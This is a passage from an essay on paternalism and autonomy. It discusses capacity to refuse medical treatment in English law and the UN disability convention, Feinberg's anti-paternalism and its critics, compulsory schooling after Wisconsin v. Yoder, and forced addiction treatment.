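The Independent's *Patient can refuse treatment* (1993), a law report, sets out the test that Thorpe applied. A patient must take in and retain the information about the treatment, believe it, and weigh it to arrive at a choice. Thorpe found that schizophrenia had impaired C's general capacity, but that C had understood the information, believed it in his own way and chosen clearly. He ordered the hospital not to amputate, then or in the future, without C's written consent. (Some commentators took the order's reach into the future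 as support for advance directives.)

C never had the amputation and did not die of gangrene. He moved from Broadmoor to a psychiatric hostel, where he lived until his death. His survival doesn't affect whether the ruling was right, and it doesn't show that he judged the risk well, since about one patient in seven survives even when the chance of survival is 15 per cent.

In Feinberg's terms, C had less autonomy as capacity than most people, and little autonomy as condition after three decades in a locked hospital. But he was above the competence threshold, so he had the full right. Another patient with the same diagnosis may be in a very different position. Open Justice Court of Protection's *Unwanted amputation and its likely aftermath* (2020) describes a Mr Smith, who also had paranoid schizophrenia and a blackened foot. He believed that a former neighbour was causing the pain with a gadget,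 so he could not see what gangrene or surgery had to do with it. C wanted to keep his foot and understood the risk. Mr Smith, who lacked that understanding, was closer to Feinberg's man who mistakes arsenic for salt.

### The Mental Capacity Act

The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* put the idea of capacity into statute for England and Wales. Others must assume that an adult has capacity unless she is proved to lack it. They must take all practicable steps to help her decide before concluding that she cannot, and they may not infer incapacity merely from an unwise decision. If she lacks capacity, whoever decides for her must act in her best interests and consider whether a less restrictive measure would work.

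The test is functional, meaning it concerns what a person can do with the information about a particular decision. The Act treats her as unable to decide if she cannot understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a decision. The information can be explained to her in simple language or pictures, and she need not remember it for long. Her inability must also result from an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain, which can be temporary.

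This kind of capacity lies somewhere between two of Feinberg's ideas. His competence threshold concerns a person's general abilities, while voluntariness concerns a single choice. Under the Act, a woman may have the capacity to choose her lunch but not to choose between two operations, so the English test covers part of what Feinberg assessed as voluntariness. The rule about unwise decisions matches his view that unreasonable choices can be voluntary.

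The Act does not mention belief, the second part of Thorpe's test, but judges kept treating it as part of understanding until 2024, when the Court of Appeal decided the case of Sudiksha Thirumalesh. She was 19, dying of a rare mitochondrial disease, and fully conscious. Doctors wanted to move her to palliative care. She did not believe she was about to die and wanted to go to North America for an experimental treatment and "die trying to live". Two psychiatrists thought she had capacity, but the trial judge ruled that she could not weigh information she did not believe.

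The Court of Appeal overturned that ruling after her death. It reasoned that disbelief may be a sign that a patient cannot understand or weigh the facts, but does not prove it. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Belief and mental capacity*, written by a barrister who acted in the appeal, reproduces this reasoning. The same website's *Capacity, insight and professional cultures* (2025) describes a newer decision, *CT v Lambeth*, as in many ways a companion to the appeal ruling.

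English courts now ask whether a patient can understand and weigh what her doctors tell her. If she can, she keeps her right to decide even if she gets the facts wrong. Feinberg would probably have been less permissive, since he would let a policeman stop a pedestrian from crossing a bridge if the pedestrian thinks the warning about it is a lie.

Judges describe the right in terms as strong as Feinberg's. In the Court of Protection's *Wye Valley NHS Trust v Mr B* (2015), the judge wrote that a capable adult has an "absolute right" to refuse treatment, need not justify the refusal to anyone, and suffers a criminal assault if doctors treat her without consent. Mr B, who was 73 and needed an amputation to save his life, lacked capacity, so the judge could have ordered the operation, but he refused. Stowe Family Law's *Court refuses lifesaving amputation for 73 year-old* (2015) reports that Mr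 B had said he was not afraid of death and did not want the operation. Doctors would have had to sedate him to overcome his resistance, and the loss of the foot would have continually reminded him that they had ignored his wishes. A person without capacity cannot make the final decision, but his wishes can still be the most important consideration in judging his interests.

### Should the bar rise with the risk?

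The year before *Re C*, the Court of Appeal had considered the case of T, a woman who refused a blood transfusion under the influence of her mother, a Jehovah's Witness. T was not mentally ill, and it was unclear whether anyone had told her that she might die without the blood. The court held that doctors could lawfully give it to her. Lord Donaldson said the test is whether a patient's capacity has fallen below the level needed for a refusal of that importance. A refusal that risks death would then require more capacity than a refusal of a sleeping pill.

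Philosophers and doctors have argued since 1984 about whether assessments of capacity should depend on the risk of the patient's decision. Berens and Kim (2022), in *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?*, reviewed 41 publications that took a position. In 22, the writers held that the threshold of capacity itself should rise with the risk. In another 12, they held that only the amount of evidence required to show capacity should rise, and in the remaining seven they endorsed neither view.

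Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock are the best-known defenders of a threshold for capacity that rises with the danger of the patient's choice. They argue that it fits how people ordinarily judge competence and better balances a patient's self-determination against her welfare. It also balances the risk that doctors obey a patient who cannot really decide against the risk that they overrule one who can. The harm from the first error grows as the choice becomes more dangerous.

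Kim and Berens (2023) defend the same position in *Risk-Sensitive Assessment of Decision-Making Capacity*. They picture decision-making ability on a scale from 0, a coma, to 100, perfect ability, with a zone of uncertainty in the middle. Suppose that a fixed threshold is at 50, while a variable one is at 40 for a choice between two similar antibiotics and at 60 for refusing life-saving surgery. Switching from the fixed threshold to the variable one would let a woman who scores 45 choose her own antibiotic, but would stop a woman who scores 55 from refusing surgery. Under the variable threshold, fewer capable people are therefore overruled when little is at stake, and fewer incapable people come to grave harm, but more capable people are overruled about the decisions that matter most in their lives.

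Mark Wicclair, the most persistent critic, fears that assessors who want to prevent a dangerous choice will set the threshold too high for the patient to meet. The promise to respect every competent choice would then be empty, because people would count as competent only when others were willing to respect what they chose. He also fears that doctors may judge a badly confused patient competent when she agrees with them. Some critics say that those who favor a rising threshold confuse whether a patient is able to decide with whether others should respect her decision. *Ditching decision-making capacity* goes further and proposes abandoning the concept of capacity.

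The most common objection is that a threshold that rises with risk treats consent and refusal differently. Pugh (2024), in *Capacity, Autonomy, and Risk*, imagines that Joe needs a safe, simple operation to remove a cancer that may otherwise kill him. Agreeing is low-risk and refusing is high-risk, so Joe may be competent to agree but not to refuse. This is very odd, because he has to understand the same facts about the cancer and the surgery to decide either way. It is also hard to see what his consent is worth if he could not validly refuse.

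Defenders disagree about how to answer. Buchanan and Brock accept the asymmetry as a real implication of their view. Brock adds that consent and refusal come from different reasoning, because the reasoning leads to different choices. Others, including Govert den Hartogh, say that a refusal only gives doctors more reason to check whether the patient can decide. Den Hartogh holds that if the patient cannot, his consent is invalid as well as his refusal. In *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?* he compares decisions to sums, where a wrong answer suggests that someone cannot do the calculation and a right answer suggests that he can. The comparison works when there is a right answer, but there is none to the question of whether to live with one foot.

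Another defender, Wilks, describes an acrobat who is competent to walk a tightrope with a net but not without one. Pugh replies that walking a tightrope competently includes doing it safely, whereas people can make a decision competently and still come to great harm. He prefers to keep the threshold fixed and require better evidence when more is at stake. If Joe refuses the surgery, his doctors should talk to him for longer, call in a specialist and perhaps ask his family what he has valued in the past. Better evidence reduces both kinds of error, whereas a higher threshold reduces one only by increasing the other. Doctors don't investigate every patient this thoroughly because it takes time and can distress people or undermine their trust in themselves.

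Wilks objects that the difference between requiring more evidence of capacity and raising the threshold for it is only verbal, since a teacher who sets an easier exam has lowered the standard. Pugh answers that an easier exam lets more students pass without changing what it means to have learned the material. This seems right, and the difference matters in practice. A doctor who asks for more evidence can still find that the patient is capable of refusing, whereas one who raises the threshold may overrule him even after finding that he is no less able to decide than before.

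Several psychiatrists interviewed for *Difficult Capacity Cases* said that they set a higher threshold for capacity when the risk is higher. In one case, an assessor found that a woman with anorexia and trouble swallowing lacked capacity to decide what to eat. After a speech and language therapist established that certain foods were less likely to choke her than people had thought, a psychiatrist found that she had capacity.

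Berens and Kim count Feinberg among the supporters of a threshold that rises with risk, but in *Harm to Self* he applies the rising standard to voluntariness. He judges voluntariness choice by choice, so Joe's consent can be voluntary enough while his refusal is not. This makes it less odd to accept one and not the other. Wicclair's worry about disguised paternalism remains, and Pugh's insistence on evidence is the better safeguard against it.

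### A right that requires no capacity

All these writers agree that a person needs some level of capacity to have the right to decide. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which monitors the convention of the same name, rejects this requirement in *General comment No. 1* (2014). It bases its position on Article 12 of the convention, which gives disabled people the same legal capacity as everyone else, whatever the decision is about.

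The Committee distinguishes legal capacity from mental capacity. Legal capacity means holding rights and duties and being able to exercise them, as when someone buys a house or refuses an operation. Mental capacity means skill at making decisions, which varies from person to person. The Committee says that everyone has legal capacity because they are human, and that no deficit in mental capacity can justify taking it away. This contradicts Feinberg's rule that a person must have some capacity for self-government to have a right to it.

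The Committee objects to denying legal capacity on any of three grounds. In C's case, a hospital might overrule him because he has schizophrenia, because his choice will probably kill him, or because he cannot weigh the information. The Mental Capacity Act already forbids relying merely on a diagnosis or on the fact that a choice is unwise, but it depends on the third ground, known as the functional test. The Committee says that states apply this test in a discriminatory way to disabled people. It also objects that the test rests on the assumption that the inner workings of a human mind can be measured, and that people who fail it are denied a basic right.

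People should have support instead. They might choose someone they trust to explain the options, or write down their wishes in advance. If nobody can find out what a person wants even after significant efforts, others should follow the best interpretation of her will and preferences, not their own view of her best interests. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities tells states to abolish substitute decision-making, and says that offering support alongside it is not enough. The Committee originally defined substitute decision-making by three features, joined by "and": the state removes a person's legal capacity, someone else can appoint a decision-maker for her, and the decision-maker follows her supposed best interests. In 2018 it changed "and" to "or", which brings many more arrangements under the ban.

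The charge of discrimination has some force against the English Act. Two patients may be equally unable to weigh a risk, but only the one with an impairment of the mind or brain can lose the right to decide. Feinberg's competence threshold applies to everybody, so he could accept this criticism and keep it. He also sets the threshold so low that the great majority of disabled adults pass.

The Committee's doubts about reading minds are harder to limit to capacity assessments. If nobody can judge whether Mr Smith is able to weigh the facts about his foot, it is unclear how anyone can judge that a drunk man at a cliff edge doesn't mean to jump. The Committee also wants to protect people from undue influence, which it recognises by signs such as fear, threats and deception in their dealings with a supporter. Finding those signs is easier than measuring capacity, but somebody still has to decide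 whether a choice is really the person's own. When a patient is in a coma, whoever interprets her will is making the decision, however faithfully he interprets it. It seems more accurate to say that he owes her loyalty than that she is exercising a right to decide.

The disagreement matters most in Mr Smith's case. A soft paternalist may treat his foot, since he has not knowingly chosen to risk death. On the Committee's reading, doctors may explain, persuade and support, but if he still refuses, they must leave the gangrene untreated. Defenders of this reading can point out how often doctors have been wrong about people like C. But C's case came out well because a court examined his capacity and found it sufficient.

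*Support for decision-making guidance in England* discusses a compromise from the legal scholar Peter Bartlett, in which someone else may act for a person who lacks capacity but must act as her agent. Bartlett admits that this is inconsistent with the Committee's reading of the convention, because incapacity would still trigger the arrangement, but he thinks it could be within the convention's spirit. Critics reply that it keeps the old distinction between people who have capacity and people who do not. Mr B's case suggests that the compromise could work, since the judge gave so much weight to what Mr B wanted, but the English test does not require other judges to do the same.

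The two sides have not moved much closer. In 2025 the Committee told Finland, Canada and other states to end substitute decision-making (International Disability Alliance, *IDA's Compilation of CRPD Committee's Concluding Observations*, 2025). The World Health Organization now sides with the Committee. According to *Paradigm shifts in mental health legislation*, its 2006 guidance accepted substitute decisions for people who lacked capacity, but its 2023 guidance presumes that everyone has legal capacity. England still had the functional test in August 2026. *Reframing involuntary treatment as a sentinel event*, published that January, describes the debate over involuntary treatment as heated.

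### Why should a competent refusal be decisive?

Suppose a patient clearly has capacity, refuses an amputation and will probably die as a result. Why should her refusal settle the matter? In his 1983 article, Feinberg sets out four ways a person's right to decide might relate to her own good, by which he means something like self-fulfilment.

The right might be just a means to the chooser's good. Mill often argues this way. Adults usually know their own interests far better than officials do, and they develop their judgement by using it, so letting them choose will usually serve them best. On this view, the right ends when we can be sure that a choice is bad for the chooser. To defend C's refusal, we would have to show that he was better off with a 15 per cent chance of surviving with both feet than with an 85 per cent chance of surviving with one.

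Or a person's right and her good might always coincide, because overruling her always does her more harm than it prevents. Mill could then oppose all paternalism while still aiming only to reduce harm. Feinberg grants that overruling a person always does her some harm, but says Mill never showed, and could not show, that this harm is always greater than the harm prevented. It is very hard to believe that it would be greater for a patient who would recover from the operation and live contentedly for twenty years.

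Feinberg prefers to treat the right as basic. It is not derived from the person's good, and it takes priority when the two conflict. A rash person's life belongs to her even when she endangers it, so she decides what to do with it. The remaining option is a compromise that treats the right and the person's good as equally fundamental and weighs them case by case. People who accept it can respect most refusals and still override a few.

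To defend the basic right, Feinberg asks the reader to imagine being the person overruled. If you have made a factual mistake, you would welcome correction. If you disagree with others about what is good for you, or about which risks are worth taking, you would not want their values to replace yours. You might know that your choice is bad for you and make it anyway, for the sake of other people or a cause. If you later regret the choice, you may still not wish that someone had forcibly prevented it. Feinberg concludes that self-rule has little meaning without a right to make mistakes.

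Pugh supports part of this with an example from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. A man smokes although he knows that smoking is against his interests. If we should respect his decision, it cannot be because the decision is good evidence of what is best for him. So autonomy must matter for some other reason, such as letting people live by their own values. But the example shows only that the right has some weight of its own, which someone who favours balancing can accept. Feinberg's thought experiment has a similar limit, because although people usually resent being overruled at the time, they might, when thinking ahead calmly, want others to stop them from making one or two fatal mistakes.

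In *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, Arneson doubts that personal sovereignty supplies an argument against paternalism. He argues that a ban on paternalism is already part of what Feinberg means by sovereignty, and that accepting a whole is not a reason for accepting one of its parts. Arneson once defended a right to make one's own mistakes, but he now thinks that hard paternalism can be acceptable and even required. The paper argues that the principled arguments against hard paternalism fail, without trying to prove that view.

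Arneson's main argument is that any right can protect something important in one case and something trivial in another. A right to property covers a house and also a spare shirt button. A right not to be killed covers even a man two seconds from hitting the ground after falling from a high building, though someone who shoots him on the way down takes almost nothing from him. Similarly, a seat belt law barely affects a driver's control over her life, while a theocracy that dictates every important choice destroys it. Arneson calls it "fanaticism" to insist on the right when the interference is slight and the good at stake is enormous. Malm (2005), in *Feinberg's Anti-Paternalism and the Balancing Strategy*, likewise points out that on Feinberg's position it makes no difference whether the harm is big or the coercion needed to prevent it is small.

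Arneson's argument weakens Feinberg's theory more than it weakens *Re C*. Cutting off a man's leg while he objects is about as serious as an interference can be, so someone who weighs the interference against the benefit to the patient could still let C refuse. The theories give different answers when the operation is smaller. Suppose a competent patient will certainly die unless a surgeon removes the tip of one toe, and he refuses because he dislikes hospitals. Feinberg and the English courts would let him die. Arneson's reasoning supports operating, and many people would agree. Feinberg could answer that holding a man down and cutting him is never a slight interference, however little is removed. That is a good point, but it relies on the degree of interference, which his theory treats as irrelevant.

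Grill (2010), in *Anti-paternalism and Invalidation of Reasons*, explains that for Feinberg, C's interest in staying alive is not a valid reason for coercing him, so it isn't weighed against his liberty at all and could not even break a tie. Other reasons remain valid. If C had been carrying an infection that endangered other patients, the hospital could still have counted the danger to them.

Grill thinks it is unreasonable to rule out a reason in this way. He describes a calm, intelligent, well-informed woman who wants to live but has miscalculated the strength of a bridge. Grill argues that her choice to cross is highly voluntary, so Feinberg has to let her fall. Feinberg can reply that she does not know the bridge will collapse, and that when death is likely, even a small mistake can make a choice not voluntary enough. Grill's other objections are more troubling. He asks why we may coerce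 a substantially autonomous young teenager for her own good, but not an adult who is only a little more competent. He also points to peculiar jumps between very similar cases.

In a hospital, such a jump could be a matter of life and death. Two patients with gangrene might give the same confused reasons for refusing surgery, one just above the line for capacity and the other just below it. A high chance of death would be a powerful reason to operate on the patient below the line but would count for nothing with the patient above it. Mr B's case makes the jump smaller, because his wishes kept much of their weight although he lacked capacity. But Feinberg's theory still gives the chance of death no weight when a patient is just above the line. A balancing view avoids the jump by letting the weight of a refusal grow gradually with the patient's capacity. Eastman recommended roughly this to the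 court in *Re C*. He said autonomy should carry less weight the more impaired the patient is, though he thought it should be paramount for someone with no impairment.

Grill considers milder forms of anti-paternalism that give less weight to a person's good instead of ignoring it. He objects that any discount will still give the wrong answer in some cases, where the good at stake outweighs the loss of liberty but no longer does once it is discounted. Discounting the good is a much smaller fault than ignoring it altogether.

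Hospitals still have good reason to follow an absolute rule, even if balancing is correct in principle. Doctors who are allowed to weigh a patient's good against her refusal will sometimes misjudge. They cannot know what a foot is worth to her, and C's psychiatrist let an outdated prognosis affect her view of his mind. A firm rule also lets patients seek help without fearing that they will wake up without a leg. But these reasons, like Mill's, depend on how often other people are wrong. Feinberg wanted a right that holds even against someone certain to be correct, and he bases it on the conviction that a person's life is her own.

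## Compulsory schooling: building the capacity before the right exists

C could refuse an amputation because he was above the competence threshold. A six-year-old is below it, so making her go to school doesn't violate her sovereignty. But schooling differs from treating an incapable patient, because adults override the child's choices partly to build the capacity on which her later right to decide for herself will depend. It is less clear how many years of schooling this purpose justifies, or who should prevail when parents, the state and the child disagree.

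### The Amish and the ninth grade

Three fathers in Green County, Wisconsin, took their children out of school after the eighth grade. The children were 14 and 15, and state law required attendance until 16, so a county court fined each father five dollars. The men appealed on religious grounds, and the Supreme Court settled the dispute in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972).

The families were Amish, members of Christian communities that farm, live apart from the modern world and do without cars, telephones and television. They accepted eight years of school because children had to be able to read the Bible, farm well and deal with outsiders. They objected to high school because it taught teenagers to compete and seek worldly success. It also kept them away from home when, in the families' view, they should be learning farm and household work and preparing for adult baptism, when they would promise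 to live by the church's rules. Before the trial, the fathers' lawyer proposed a compromise already used in Pennsylvania, where children spent three hours a week with an Amish teacher, worked at home the rest of the time and kept a journal. The state superintendent refused because he did not consider this equivalent to an ordinary education.

Wisconsin argued that people need education to take part in democracy and to support themselves, and that some Amish children would leave their community badly prepared for life outside it. The state also claimed that children had their own right to a secondary education, whatever their parents wished. Chief Justice Burger, writing for the Court, accepted that the state had a strong interest in education but thought that one or two more years would add little. The Amish had supported themselves in America for more than two hundred years, and there was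 no evidence that those who left became a burden. He held that the constitutional protection of religion prevented Wisconsin from forcing these parents to send their children to high school. Parents who rejected modern values for purely philosophical reasons, as Thoreau did at Walden Pond, would not have had this protection.

A person can support herself and still find most careers closed to her. Justice White, who joined the majority but thought the question close, took this problem more seriously than Burger did. He thought that some Amish children might want to be physicists, ballet dancers or historians, and that the state could legitimately try to give them an alternative to the life they had grown up in. He sided with the parents largely because the children had already had eight years of school and there was no evidence that they would be unable to learn more later. Justice Douglas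 cited research that found a 30 per cent loss of members in one Pennsylvania church, and other reports of up to 50 per cent, whereas Burger had called the state's worry about children who leave highly speculative.

Douglas dissented in part because the majority had set aside the children's own wishes. Burger reasoned that only the parents' rights were at issue because the state had prosecuted them, and he left open what should happen if a child wanted to attend high school and her parents forbade it. Douglas replied that exempting the parents inevitably imposed their religion on their children. A child who wanted to be a pianist, an astronaut or an oceanographer would have to break with Amish tradition, and the child's future was at stake. Frieda Yoder, who was 15, had testified that she left school because of her own religious beliefs, so Douglas agreed that her father should win. Nobody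 had asked Vernon Yutzy or Barbara Miller for their views, and Douglas wanted the Wisconsin courts to hear them. He thought this was practical because a 1968 survey had found only 256 school-age Amish children in the state.

American courts still treat such disputes mainly as a matter of parents' rights. In *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), the Supreme Court relied on *Yoder* in ruling six to three that parents may withdraw their children from lessons that threaten to undermine the parents' religious beliefs.

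### Rights held in trust

In *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980), Feinberg starts instead from the adult the child will become. Children share some rights with adults, such as the right not to be assaulted, and have others because they depend on adults for food, shelter and care. They cannot yet use rights that require a capacity for choice, such as the free exercise of religion. Feinberg argues that these rights are still held in trust for the child, somewhat as a trustee looks after money until an heir comes of age. A two-month-old baby cannot use a right to walk down the street, but anyone who cut off her legs would violate that right in advance. Feinberg calls these rights, taken together, the child's right to an open future.

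The idea has spread beyond schooling. Millum (2014), in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future*, notes that writers cite it in debates over cochlear implants for deaf children, tests for late-onset genetic diseases and genetic enhancement. Darby (2013), in *The child's right to an open future*, asks whether it applies to circumcision.

According to *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001), a commentary on Feinberg's essay, his trustee protects a child's rights against the child herself as well as against other people. A seven-year-old who gives up learning to read closes off most occupations before she knows what they are, and the result is the same if her parents keep her from learning. Either way, someone is making a choice that belongs to the adult she will become, who cannot yet object. Feinberg wanted education to send the child into adult life "with as many open opportunities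 as possible".

This reasoning may give a different answer from Douglas's in Frieda Yoder's case. He asked what she wanted, and she wanted to leave school. Someone protecting the future adult might have kept her there anyway, because at 15 she had little experience of any other way of life. Douglas's approach makes more sense the closer a child is to the threshold. He cited psychologists who thought that 14-year-olds approach adults in moral and intellectual maturity. If they are right, Frieda's opinion deserved a lot of weight, though a seven-year-old's would not have.

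### How a child comes to govern herself

Children become capable of self-government gradually, so guardians cannot make every decision until a certain birthday and then hand over control. As Feinberg explains in *Harm to Self*, nobody can create her own character from nothing, because she needs some character to choose with. A baby already has a temperament, which affects how she responds to whatever adults do. As she grows, the character she has already formed plays a larger part in shaping who she becomes.

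Suppose parents give their curious six-year-old a book about insects. At nine she chooses her own books, and at thirteen she spends the summer helping a local naturalist and argues with her father about pesticides. Her parents influence every step, but her own contribution grows gradually, without a particular day on which she takes over.

Adults have to supply the habit of reasonable self-criticism, since a child cannot reason her way into it before she has it. After that she strengthens it by using it and can revise her other convictions a few at a time. Feinberg compares this to sailors rebuilding their ship at sea, an image he borrows from the philosophers Otto Neurath and Gerald Dworkin. He makes an exception for children whom adults severely manipulate, indoctrinate or coerce throughout childhood. These children may have no real share in making themselves.

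Responsibility also has to grow gradually. A boy who looks after the family's hens must notice when their water freezes, decide what to do about it, and explain to his mother if there are no eggs. If she checks the water every morning before he wakes up, the hens will be fine but he will learn very little. A guardian who decides everything therefore fails, even if all her decisions are good, because the child never practises the ability she is supposed to help him develop. She has to let him make some mistakes and choose ones he can recover from, so she might trust him with the hens for years before she trusts him with the tractor.

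Judged this way, an Amish upbringing has strengths. Amish teenagers do work that other people depend on, which probably builds initiative and reliability better than another year of school. It is less clear that they learn to question the rules they grew up with. Richard Arneson and Ian Shapiro, in a critique of *Yoder* that Millum cites, argue that children have a claim to an education that enables them to reflect critically on their values. High school doesn't guarantee this either, since a graduate could easily be like Feinberg's man who buys only green shirts because they are in fashion.

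### Where the guardian's authority ends

Once a person reaches the competence threshold, this justification for overruling her no longer applies. More schooling might still improve her judgement, but it would not add to her right to decide for herself. A thirty-year-old who is bad with money might benefit greatly from a bookkeeping course. The state may offer her one but may not make her attend, although it could have made her study arithmetic when she was ten. If the state could force people to study whenever doing so might make them more capable, it could force them to study all their lives, because almost everyone could become more capable.

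Feinberg admits that the age of full maturity is arbitrary. He does not explain why a near-adult has more than the local autonomy her parents grant her, but presumably it is because the right rests on capacity. A girl has almost the same capacity the day before her eighteenth birthday as the day after, so it would be strange if all her authority over her own life came from her parents before that birthday and none of it did afterwards. For example, it is hard to accept that her parents could choose her husband the day before she turns eighteen.

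This fits awkwardly with Feinberg's view that the right is all-or-nothing. We could reconcile the two by extending the idea he takes from Wikler and setting different thresholds for different tasks. A girl might then be entitled to choose her friends at twelve and her religion at fifteen, but not to take out a mortgage until eighteen. *Circumscribed Autonomy* supports the first part of this, pointing out that people wrongly conclude that children cannot make any decisions because small children cannot make momentous ones. Separate thresholds would also partly answer Grill, who asked why we may coerce a capable teenager but not a slightly more capable adult.

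Separate thresholds are harder to administer than a single age. Yong (2025) argues in *Gillick is more than a gimmick* that English family courts have no clear and uniform approach to children's autonomy, so their rulings are often unpredictable and contradictory. A fixed age is crude, but a person who reaches it does not have to convince a judge that she is mature. That matters because judges may be quicker to find maturity in people whose choices they approve of, as Wicclair feared would happen in assessments of patients.

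### Can anyone keep a future open?

Claudia Mills questioned Feinberg's proposal in *The child's right to an open future?* (2003). One difficulty is that a child who trains as a gymnast for twenty hours a week cannot spend those hours at the piano. Millum argues that Feinberg's method implies a right to a maximally open future, since Feinberg derives the child's right from adult rights and gives no way to rank the choices those rights protect. But adults have a right to publish newspapers and to broadcast their political views on television, and giving every child the means to do so would bankrupt parents or the state.

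A less demanding rule would only forbid parents to close options, but Millum thinks this is implausible too. He imagines a sect that admits only people baptised as infants. Its leader offers to baptise Graeme's daughter free of charge, and Graeme refuses, so she can never join. In another example, Shamina takes an attractive job in a different city, where her son's new school is adequate but has no music lessons and teaches one fewer foreign language. Neither parent seems to have violated their child's rights.

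There is also no neutral way to count options. Amish life is one of them, and a teenager who spends these years in a public high school may find it hard to take up later. Burger similarly warned that two more years of compulsory school would largely shape the children's religious future. A state that tries to maximise children's options has to decide which matter most, and people disagree deeply about that.

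Most defenders of the right therefore ask for less. In *Feinberg, Mills, and the child's right to an open future*, a reply to Mills, Mianna Lotz holds that parents should help provide a range of feasible and valuable options and develop their child's ability to reflect on them. Millum finds such moderate views plausible but points out that they need a further argument about which options a child is owed, and that Feinberg does not supply one. In *No right to an open future*, Millum concludes that any justified claims of this kind rest on the child's interests or on other uncontroversial rights.

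Millum also denies that an adult's future right can be violated in advance in the way Feinberg supposes. To respect someone's autonomy is to respect what she decides now. If Amitabh agrees today to lend Bailu his pen, it does not matter that he would refuse tomorrow. A baby has made no decision to respect. Millum says the example of the baby's legs is misleading because cutting them off violates a right the baby already has and destroys a capacity, not just a set of options.

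Feinberg has a good answer to part of this. Amitabh makes his own decision about the pen, but parents who bind their baby daughter to a marriage make a decision that she will have to live with as a grown woman, and she will have a complaint against them even though she could not object at the time. But this gives her a complaint only against choices that others impose on her, not a claim to any particular range of options. Feinberg's own distinction between sovereignty and de facto freedom counts against him here. If Frieda Yoder at 25 wanted to study physics and did not know enough algebra, she would have fewer options than other people, but nobody would be overruling her.

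The case for compulsory schooling is therefore stronger when it rests on capacity. Millum thinks few philosophers would deny that children have a claim to develop into people who can exercise their rights. To do that, a child has to learn to reason, find out that people live in different ways, and practise making choices. These needs are enough to justify overruling parents who refuse all schooling, and White said such a refusal would have made *Yoder* a very different case for him. They are a much weaker reason to require the ninth and tenth grades, which probably add more to a child's options than to her ability to choose among them. White was right that the case was close, and asking the children, as Douglas proposed, would have improved the decision whatever the outcome.

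### Children who may never reach the threshold

In *Disabling Intervention*, McDonough and Taylor (2021) object to how philosophers usually justify paternalism in education, as a temporary measure that helps children become normally rational adults. Harry Brighouse defends it as a way to equip children for a flourishing life, and Gina Schouten as a way to turn them into people whom it would be insulting to treat paternalistically. On this view, students with intellectual disabilities look like permanently unfinished adults. Schools assign them a "mental age" below their real one and often teach them little about sex or citizenship, on the assumption that other people will always decide for them. Students who never get to exercise their judgement may then appear to need a guardian.

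McDonough's son Owen is 25 and autistic, with a diagnosis of moderate to severe intellectual disability. He loves to message his friends and is meticulous about spelling, but he insists on capitalising every word. His parents tried for years to correct this. Then an uncle suggested that the capitals might help Owen keep track of words as he reads, and he seems to read his own messages aloud more easily than those of friends who write in the usual way. McDonough and Taylor admit this is speculative, but if a teacher had corrected the habit, Owen might have lost something that helped him.

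A defender of capacity-building could reply that such a teacher has confused being capable with seeming normal. McDonough and Taylor anticipate this reply and answer that the theories contain the same confusion. Brighouse's account of children's interests, for example, relies on advanced language and abstract reasoning. This criticism of Brighouse is fair, but it applies less to Feinberg. His threshold is low, and a person above it does not have to reason or write as most adults do to run his own life. Owen's capitals also harm nobody, so even a soft paternalist who doubted Owen's competence would have no reason to stop him.

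The objection is much stronger for a child who will probably never reach even a low threshold. No future adult will inherit her rights, so the trust gives no reason to educate her. The reason has to come from her own interests, including her interest in making whatever choices she can, such as what to wear or whom to sit with. McDonough and Taylor see promise in Sigal Ben-Porath's "structured paternalism", in which adults offer children a limited set of choices suited to how they actually make decisions, without treating adult reasoning as the standard. They doubt this is enough, because teachers who expect little of a student may not recognise her decisions. It would help if teachers had to give a student real practice in choosing before concluding that she cannot do it.

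## Forced addiction treatment: overriding a choice in order to restore choice

Forced addiction treatment overrides adults who may well have the right to decide for themselves, whereas compulsory schooling overrides children who do not yet have it. If a thirty-year-old woman uses heroin and refuses treatment, many people who would never force an operation on her would still force her into a clinic, because they think heroin has taken away her ability to choose and treatment can give it back. If they are right, forcing her into treatment overrules her now but restores the capacity she will need to make her own decisions later.

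The bioethicist Arthur Caplan, in *Denying autonomy in order to create it* (2008), argued that restoring the autonomy that addiction took away may justify temporary mandatory treatment. The blog post *addiction and autonomy* (2008) summarises an earlier version of his argument, in which addiction by definition overpowers a person's free will, and medicines such as buprenorphine restore it. On this view, forcing someone to take them violates her liberty in order to restore her free will.

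Caplan's article deals with naltrexone, which blocks opioid receptors so that opioids no longer produce a high. Patients usually receive it as a monthly injection. Buprenorphine attaches to the same receptors but prevents withdrawal and reduces craving, according to the Massachusetts Department of Public Health's *Section 35 Data Brief* (2026). It fits the claim about free will better than naltrexone does, because it weakens the desire that allegedly overpowers the woman. On naltrexone, she may still want the drug even though it no longer gives her a high.

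Caplan's reasoning supports forced treatment only temporarily, until the patient can choose for herself. After that she may refuse the next injection, even if she plans to go back to heroin.

### Was the refusal her own?

The argument can be read as soft or hard paternalism. On the soft reading, the woman's refusal is not voluntary enough to count, because it comes from craving and fear of withdrawal. On the hard reading, her refusal is voluntary, and the state overrides it so that she will have more autonomy later. Caplan's premise that addiction overpowers the will suggests the soft reading. His title, which refers to denying autonomy, suggests the hard one, because a person must still have autonomy for anyone to deny it.

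Philosophers disagree about whether addiction undermines autonomy. Louis Charland argued that we should presume that people who depend on heroin cannot consent to trials in which doctors prescribe it to them, reversing the usual presumption. He thinks compulsion is part of what dependence is, and that it makes people give too much weight to the benefits of heroin. *Problems of Control*, an article on capacity law, notes that English judges reason in much the same way about patients with anorexia who refuse treatment. Bennett Foddy and Julian Savulescu reply that addictive desires are unusually strong but otherwise ordinary desires for pleasure. According to *Shades of grey*, they hold that addicted people remain fully autonomous and that only an irresistible force makes a choice non-autonomous.

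Foddy and Savulescu's standard is too weak for a soft paternalist. It resembles Aristotle's narrow idea of compulsion, which Feinberg rejected. A craving can distort a choice without being irresistible. Feinberg's variable standard would also require the choice to be highly voluntary, because an overdose can kill. But Charland moves too quickly from a diagnosis to a conclusion about a particular person. A woman shaking with withdrawal who will agree to anything for a dose is in a poor state to decide. Once calm and sober, she might say that she has been through the local programme twice and came out worse each time, which is a reason a doctor can check and does not sound like craving.

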